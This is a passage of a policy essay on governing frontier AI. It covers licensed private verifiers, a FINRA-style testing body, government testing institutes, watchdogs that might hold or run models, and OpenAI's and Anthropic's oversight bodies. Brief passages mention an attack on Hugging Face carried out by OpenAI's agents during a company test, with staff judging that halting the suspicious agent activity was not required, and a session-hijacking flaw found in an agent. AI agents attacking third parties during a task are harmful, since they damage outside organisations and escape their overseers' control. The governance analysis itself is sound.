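Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and a developer could opt in to one of them. If that body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort liability (being sued for damages) when customers misuse its models. The bodies could compete on cost, how they verify compliance, and their technical standards.

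Ball thinks regulation should apply to companies rather than individual models. Developers update their models almost weekly, and legal thresholds based on the size of a training run missed some of the first reasoning models. Regulating the company also covers its internal models, research practices and security. The Hugging Face incident a year later showed why this is the right target. Ball also notes that antitrust law can stop competitors from sharing safety research directly, but a private body that works with all of them could pass it on.

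The protection covers only misuse by customers, such as a criminal who uses a model for fraud, so it is narrower than critics sometimes assume. A certificate wouldn't have shielded OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out were OpenAI's, running in the company's own test.

For misuse, though, the bargain cuts both ways. Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million a year in damages for customers' misuse, and could halve that by spending $20 million on better filters. Without a certificate it buys the filters, because they save $25 million. With a certificate it pays no damages, so the filters save it nothing and it buys them only if its certifier insists. Ball's scheme therefore makes the public safer only where the certifier demands at least as much as the fear of lawsuits would have done. (Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that promotes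 IVOs, when he wrote the proposal, and now works at OpenAI, which could benefit from it.)

Some American states have taken first steps toward regulating private watchdogs. Transparency Coalition's article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* lists the measures enacted in 2026. The coalition is a campaign group that advised lawmakers on some of them. In Virginia, HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how to license IVOs, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. In California, SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups on standards for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits. A register keeps out people with no qualifications at all, but it doesn't by itself change who picks the auditor.

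In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported the audit requirement, the first time it had backed a federal requirement of this kind. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, which had not become law as of 4 December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, developers would not know what requirements their models had to meet, and auditors would not know what to check.

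### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

LawAI and others object to licensing on the grounds that a company free to choose its verifier will choose a lenient one. Supporters answer that a verifier needs its licence, and that the government can revoke the licence if it finds the verifier ignoring violations.

Whether the threat of losing its licence keeps a verifier honest depends on how much money is at stake and how likely the government is to revoke the licence. Suppose a client worth $2 million a year in profit threatens to leave unless its verifier softens a report, and the licence is worth $20 million in future profits. Softening the report then pays if the verifier has less than a 10% chance of losing the licence over it. If the government thoroughly rechecks a fifth of all reports and catches 80% of the softened ones it rechecks, the chance of discovery is 16%. That is enough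 to keep the verifier honest if the government always revokes the licence after a discovery. If it does so only half the time, the chance of losing the licence falls to 8%, and softening the report pays again.

Governments have good reasons to hesitate before closing a licensed verifier. With five frontier developers and three licensed verifiers, closing one verifier would leave one or two developers without a certificate and the remaining verifiers without enough staff to take them on. American prosecutors faced a similar problem after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed. In 2005 they settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of trying to convict the firm, amid worries that losing it would leave only three large auditors.

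Credit ratings are the most discouraging precedent. The Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognized a small group of rating agencies, which the sellers of securities chose and paid. The agencies had reputations to protect, but in 2011 the commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The big three agencies kept their official status and still dominate the business.

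Europe's system for approving medical devices is a closer comparison for AI, because governments designate competing private bodies to approve devices and the manufacturer picks one. In 2012, journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a company with a hip implant based on a type already known to poison patients, and found an approval body willing to approve it. If AI verifiers were set up the same way, a developer would also need to find only one lenient verifier.

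Hadfield and Clark's version has a further safeguard that credit ratings lacked. If the government sets an outcome and measures it, a lenient regulator's clients will have more accidents, and the government will revoke the regulator's licence. This should work for delivery robots or self-driving cars, which have accidents often enough to count, but it can't work for the catastrophes that frontier evaluators worry about, because those are too rare. If the goal were no more than one disaster per developer in a thousand years, five developers that exactly met it would have one about every 200 years between them, and a regulator that was ten times too lenient might go 20 years before anyone could tell.

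So the government would have to judge verifiers by the quality of their checks, for example by repeating some of the checks or planting faults for the verifiers to find. That takes people who understand frontier models, and the shortage of such people in government was the reason for using private verifiers. Licensing reduces the number of experts a government needs, perhaps by a lot, but a government with no experts couldn't tell a good verifier from a bad one.

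Having the regulator assign verifiers to developers would remove most of the temptation. In the example, the client could no longer threaten to leave, so the $2 million would stop working as a bribe. Verifiers could still compete, but for the regulator's next appointment. This change fits easily into Hadfield and Clark's compulsory scheme. It fits Ball's voluntary scheme less well, because a company could refuse to join until it got a verifier it liked. That seems to me a good reason to prefer compulsion, at least for the half-dozen companies at the frontier.

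### A FINRA for AI

A single testing body would avoid the competition between verifiers, because a developer unhappy with its grade would have nowhere else to go. The proposal that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis published in July has this advantage. Three days later, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. No such body exists so far. The September accord took a different approach, and nothing public suggests that the task force has chosen one.

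Nguyen and colleagues, two of them former senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, broadly support the idea but list problems Hassabis left open. The industry would pay for the body, as sellers of securities paid the rating agencies. FINRA deals with this conflict of interest by giving public members more board seats than the industry, but public members can also come to share the companies' interests over time. Allied countries may not accept an industry-funded American body as a judge of international standards. A body with access to every unreleased frontier model would also be among the world's most attractive espionage targets.

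They would split the work three ways. People with no industry money would write the specifications for what counts as safe or tested. Developers would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public service would do the testing, and the authors suggest pairing the RAND Corporation's experience of classified research with the Center for Democracy and Technology's knowledge of civil rights. Critics of effective altruism's money would object to RAND because of its links to Coefficient Giving, but the separation itself is sensible because companies would pay for the tools without influencing what the standard says.

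Their other good idea is to tie money to access. Developers would commit to providing both for several years, including access to internal models they haven't deployed, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw one while keeping up the other. METR would gain a lot from such a contract, but the company could walk away when it expired, which a legal duty would prevent.

Two details of the July plan need changing, regardless of who runs the body. First, the plan allows at most 30 days of testing before release. That is about 21 working days, roughly the same as the 20 working days that the European code treats as a minimum. Second, a requirement to submit models before release does not cover models that developers don't intend to release.

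A boundary like this can let fraud go undetected. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding his fraud, which he ran through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority to inspect. The Securities and Exchange Commission had that authority and received several detailed warnings, but it also missed the fraud. Examiners therefore need wider powers, but they also have to follow up on the warnings they receive.

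### Government testers

A government could also skip private bodies and do the testing itself. The United States and Britain each have an institute for this: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department and the AI Security Institute (AISI) in London. Both were called the AI Safety Institute when they began in 2023.

Governments' greatest advantage over private watchdogs is secret knowledge. To test whether a model helps with nuclear weapons, an evaluator has to know which details matter, and sharing many of those details with people who lack a clearance is a crime. Anthropic has relied on the US nuclear weapons agency for this since 2024. Secret knowledge also mattered in December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies told the US government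 first and kept the methods secret. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after a briefing from the Americans, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). A private watchdog probably could not have got that briefing.

Government testers have also found practical faults. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found a way for an attacker to take over sessions of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. OpenAI fixed the flaw within a day. It also reported that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

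These institutes have less legal power than people tend to think. Under an order that Trump issued in June 2026, developers can give American security agencies up to 30 days of early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities, but the arrangement is voluntary and the agencies can't stop a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). AISI also depends on agreements with developers. State backing gives both institutes clearances, secure buildings and responses from companies, but it doesn't yet give them a right of access to developers.

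The drawback of government evaluators is political control. President Biden's administration set up the American institute, and Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office. In June 2025 his commerce secretary renamed the institute and told it to help American companies compete as well as to test for security risks. Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name that February and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. Voters are entitled to governments that change priorities, but an evaluator whose subject can change after an election can't offer the public the same examination every year.

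A government also has its own interests in the result. Trump announced an AI-powered website for federal services on the day he signed the accord, and his vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). An official who found a serious fault in a model that the government had just adopted would have to report it to the people who set the institute's budget. Political pressure could also work against a company. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and readers of a harsh government report on Anthropic would wonder whether the model or politics explained it.

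Britain's position is a little different because most of the companies AISI tests are American. Google DeepMind, in London, is the large exception. Ministers therefore have less national pride at stake in the results, but they also have less power over the companies. For example, Liam Byrne's committee could only ask for METR's unredacted report on Anthropic.

The proposed SAFE AI Act would make the government compete much more directly with private evaluators by placing its own evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for what their models do to third parties without permission. Transformer reports that the bill is still a discussion draft with a single Republican supporter, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The embedded officials would have the legal standing that METR's six staff at Anthropic lack, but they would also answer to whoever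 was president.

Government and private testers are therefore poor replacements for each other. Nguyen and colleagues suggest sorting findings from the start into public ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of what a model can do, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit. A government institute could then handle weapons and cryptography, while private evaluators examine training, monitoring and internal use, where few secrets belong to the state. Both would need a legal right of entry. The private evaluators would also need the right to publish when they disagree with the government, even if a minister has already called the model safe.

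## Could a watchdog take charge of a general AI?

A developer still owns its model and decides how to use it, whether its examiner is a private non-profit or a government institute. Some people would like a neutral body to take over part or all of that role. Taking charge of a general AI could mean anything from having the right to block its release to running it every day.

### Four degrees of control

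| Degree | Legal right | Security | Computing power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a release | A contract, company charter or law that lets the body refuse, and protection from lawsuits | Enough to protect test results and company plans | Enough to repeat some tests | Millions of dollars a year |
| Holding a copy of the model | An agreement or law that states when the body may open the copy | Protection against theft by states | Almost none, unless the body runs the copy | Little for storage, much more for guarding it |
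| Controlling the developer's board | Shares or a charter that let the body appoint and remove most directors | Enough to protect company plans; the developer guards the model | None of its own | Millions of dollars a year for staff and advisers |
| Running the system | Ownership or a licence, with rules on permitted uses and on who pays for harm | Protection against theft by states, disloyal staff and the AI itself | At least part of a data centre | Anything from millions to hundreds of billions of dollars |

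These costs are rough guesses. Blocking a release costs the watchdog little but costs the company a lot. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If holding back a model cost the company 5% of its revenue for a month, it would lose about $280 million, roughly four times everything METR's donors recently pledged. A private watchdog with this power would need legal immunity, because it couldn't survive losing one lawsuit. The power would also have to cover models that the developer uses only internally.

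A watchdog could store a copy of a model on an ordinary hard drive. If the model consists of two trillion numbers, called weights, and each takes up two bytes, the file is four terabytes. Stopping a foreign intelligence service from copying that file would be harder. With its own copy, the watchdog could re-examine the model after an accident even if the developer had deleted it. But the copy would give the watchdog no control over how anyone used the developer's original. A watchdog that only wants to confirm that customers are using the model it tested doesn't need a copy. It can keep a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights.

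Running a model costs far more if the body also wants to keep up with the frontier. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. METR's $71 million is about one six-thousandth of the lower figure. A body could spend much less to run one existing model for a narrow purpose such as safety research, but stronger models would soon overtake that model.

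### Four proposals, only one clearly non-governmental

In Karnofsky's 2022 scenario, the imaginary agency IAIA helps the company Magma deploy its AI once the AI is both very powerful and reliably safe. Ideally, people would trust safe systems enough to adopt them widely, and those systems would help with research on stronger ones, so that cautious developers stayed ahead of the rest.

Karnofsky warned that if the IAIA clumsily urged governments to stop a dangerous deployment by force, it might persuade one of them to deploy the most advanced AI it could before its rivals did. He could imagine the agency supporting an AI that carried a real risk of catastrophe if others were about to deploy something worse. He wanted a high bar for that decision because whoever makes it may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first. The IAIA could be private or governmental, but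 a private version could only recommend force.

The clearly non-governmental proposal comes from Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) called for a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, independent of any government. Their single mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AIs, meaning AIs that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. The laboratories would build defensive AIs more capable than the rogue ones, keep much of the research secret, and share safe by-products, such as medical discoveries, with universities and companies. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

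Bengio wanted several laboratories so that no single failure would be fatal. If one created a rogue AI, the others would have systems of similar ability to fight it. He rejected for-profit laboratories because investors would push for products that sell, and an AI that can't act by itself is safer but has fewer commercial uses.

Staying ahead of rogue AIs would probably require a budget as large as a frontier developer's, and Bengio expected most of the money to come from governments. He acknowledged that governments might want military or political advantages in return. To address this, he proposed that democracies negotiate the funding together, under an umbrella organisation that would also set safety standards and might pool computing power. The laboratories would therefore depend on states for money, even though they were legally independent, and a large contributor that threatened to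 leave would have a lot of influence.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an intergovernmental body that would be the only one allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. States would create MAGIC by treaty and ban everyone else from such training. Cloud providers would enforce the ban, and the states would also restrict the supply of advanced chips. MAGIC would try to build safer kinds of AI in one heavily guarded facility, and would stop if it couldn't prove that a model was safe. Member countries would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries.

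Hausenloy and colleagues did not consider whether such a treaty was politically feasible. They also accepted that the threshold would have to fall as developers learned to train strong models with less computing power. In 2023 MAGIC would have started with models at about the level of GPT-4, but today its members would have to decide what to do with much stronger models that companies own and customers already use.

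Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) also proposes an intergovernmental project, but gives companies a larger role. Its model is Intelsat, which the United States and its partners founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The AGI project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI for them. The largest training run might cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and Forethought would like the project's runs to be three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. The extra computing power is meant to give the project enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

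Voting power would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, the other eight founders 15% between them, and countries that agreed to stop frontier training 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, though companies couldn't vote. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could veto these decisions, but to pass one it would need the support of at least five other founders.

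Technical safeguards would back up the votes. If feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once it works. Forethought presents this as tentative and expects many of the details to be wrong.

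### What OpenAI's foundation can do

No watchdog holds or runs a frontier model today, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body some control over the company. On paper, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, controls OpenAI's business under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured when the company restructured in October 2025. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. In safety and security decisions, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions and halt the release of a model, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

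The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for more information had caused delays many other times, and that it had met no pushback. The testimony appears in a review of OpenAI's governance by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The public still doesn't know when or why the committee asked for the two delays, so it's hard to say whether they were serious interventions or ordinary caution.

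The Hugging Face incident raises more doubts. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. It also found no public evidence that the foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the foundation had hired people to give away money. Part-time committee members without staff have to rely heavily on what managers choose to tell them.

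In September, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The restructuring terms required the foundation to have, within a year, a second director who was not on the company's board. Paul Christiano, the AI safety specialist whose marriage to one of METR's investigators raised a conflict of interest, seems to meet that requirement. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he had joined its board and safety committee but would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

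The foundation also owns a stake in OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, which pays for its charitable work. If halting a model cut OpenAI's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $10 billion. The company's directors aren't allowed to consider shareholders' interests in safety decisions, but most of them also run the foundation, and even a conscientious director might find it hard to ignore that loss.

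OpenAI's board tried a much stronger measure before the restructuring when it fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Investors objected and most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without its employees. That may change if AI does more of the research, because staff would then have less power to resist a board, whether it was right or wrong.

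### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In principle, this could lead to a more unusual kind of stewardship, in which a non-profit laboratory like Bengio's would have the help of OpenAI's researchers and the use of its computers.

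OpenAI has never publicly invoked the promise. Not For Private Gain reports that the restructuring terms require the company to keep the charter as its guiding principles, and asks OpenAI to confirm that it is still committed to the clause and explain how it is preparing to carry it out. The clause lets OpenAI decide whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough to AGI, and OpenAI would have to decide this just when the commercial value of staying in the race was highest. A watchdog could make the promise more credible by judging both questions itself. It would need access to OpenAI and the rival, but it wouldn't have to hold either company's model.

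### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission from commercial pressure. The trust holds a special class of shares with no economic value, so, unlike OpenAI's foundation, it loses no money when Anthropic's share price falls. The trust was originally meant to elect one of five directors, and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It can now elect four of seven directors.

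The trust has five seats, and its trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 it had four trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trust could reasonably ban its members from taking a job at the company for a few years after they leave, as some cooling-off rules for evaluators would.

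The trust is known to have used its powers only to choose directors, including Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings. There is no public record of it removing a director or stopping a model. It has also been slow to fill a vacancy. One of its four directors resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in late October. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, that left its appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could break a tie under the rules in force before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The trust went at least five months without a board majority that it could have had by filling the seat.

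Even a full board might not give the trust reliable control. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, with a structure that lets its seven founders elect three directors if most of them agree. For one of the trust's four seats, the board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice of director, or its attempt to remove one without alleging misconduct, and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of the founders, sits on that committee. The founders and employees together could therefore leave the trust with only three directors of its own choosing.

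It is less clear whether the trust can block a decision directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that it can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. loops found only a duty to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and assumed that the trust would then act through its directors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that earlier accounts also described a way for a large majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Outsiders can't tell how much the trust could do in a crisis, but Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the trust agreement.

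The trust and the foundation are also part of the companies they oversee, so neither is a watchdog in the strict sense, but both could benefit from one. Transluce already sends its unredacted findings on OpenAI to the foundation's safety committee, which gives the committee a source of information that managers don't control.

### Can one body run an AI and judge it?

A body that has spent billions of dollars on an AI and told the world that it is safe will find it hard to announce that it isn't. A non-profit laboratory would have the same bias, because its staff's careers and reputations would still depend on the system, and they might sincerely believe that a delay would let somebody worse get ahead.

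The obvious solution is to give the two jobs to different organisations. The United States did this with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement applies the same principle to one person. Christiano also advises the US government's testing centre, and in his work there he will take no part in any model evaluations or in anything that concerns OpenAI.

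Separating the examiner from the steward answers most of the objection, as long as the examiner doesn't depend on the steward for money or access. It doesn't guarantee good oversight, since the Three Mile Island accident happened four years after the new commission started work. Separation would also be harder to maintain under a monopoly like MAGIC. If only one organisation could build advanced AI, nearly everyone who understood such systems would work there or want to. Examiners would have no other developer to compare it with, and MAGIC could respond to a bad report by asking governments what they would do instead. Hausenloy and colleagues would welcome an outside auditing body alongside MAGIC, but that body would need its own legal right of entry from the start.

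The laboratories in Bengio's network could examine one another's work, and they would have the expertise to do it well. But they would share a mission, a funder and probably many assumptions, so they might also share blind spots.

Separation doesn't work as well for a right to block. Somebody has to judge a model before blocking it, and a watchdog that does both may start to shape its findings around the consequences. It might call a danger tolerable to avoid a fight over a delay. One solution is for the watchdog to publish its findings first and for a separate body, such as OpenAI's safety committee, to decide how to respond.

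### Theft and seizure

A watchdog that held a frontier model would attract the same spies and criminals as the developer but would have much less money to keep them out. The developer would still have its own copy, so thieves would have a second place to steal the model from.

MAGIC would rely on extreme security. It would keep its computers off the internet and protect its building with guards and biometric locks. Staff would accept monitoring of their private lives and possible prison sentences for leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which involved about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that governments can keep large secrets. The project is an awkward example, because Soviet spies inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the bomb's design.

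Bengio's several laboratories would be less likely than a single facility to leave the world with one dominant AI, but more likely to lose a model to a thief. If each of eight sites had an independent 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 15%.

Forethought's split key would protect a model much better in storage than in use. A thief would need parts of the key from six countries to decrypt a stored model. But a computer running the model has to work with the decrypted weights, and soldiers could occupy the building that houses it. The shutdown switches would discourage an occupation, since the soldiers might capture machines that no longer worked. However, the switches might also let a hacker who got into one founder's system shut down an AI that hospitals and power companies relied on.

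The objection is almost entirely right about a private watchdog. It could hire better guards, but it couldn't resist its host government, which would be very unlikely to leave a decisive military technology with a charity. At most, the watchdog could sensibly hold one part of a split key. A thief couldn't unlock the model with that part alone, and the watchdog could still refuse to help unlock it.

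### Nobody elected it

The people who run a general AI might make decisions that affect everyone, including who can use it and what it will refuse to do. Anthropic's trustees answer to one another, while the directors of a non-profit laboratory would mostly answer to its funders and its charter.

A body with a public mission may well be an improvement on the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whom nobody elected either, but that doesn't give it a right to rule. A stronger defence is that it could be held accountable in the way central banks are. Voters don't choose central bank governors, but legislatures give them a narrow task, question them in public and can change the law. Bengio's laboratories would have something similar if several parliaments approved their mission and could withdraw it. Bengio's short summary of the plan in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public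 Good AI Research Labs* calls for "democratically mandated governance", but doesn't explain how voters in one country could correct a laboratory in another.

Forethought's project would be accountable to elected governments, but their shares would be very unequal. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15% evenly, New Zealand would hold nearly 2% of the shares. Another 10% would be set aside for cooperating countries, with half divided equally and half by population. If all the non-founding countries cooperated, India would receive about 1%. Forethought admits that the arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population and defends it as possibly the only feasible alternative to control by one country. That may be true, but Indians have little reason to accept the argument.

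A watchdog needs much less democratic authority to delay an AI than to run one. If it wrongly holds back a model for a month, the public loses a month's use of it, and elected politicians can overrule the decision. There may be no one who can overrule a watchdog that is running a general AI badly. A legislature could therefore reasonably let a watchdog impose a short delay, perhaps 30 days, and leave any longer ban to a court or a minister.
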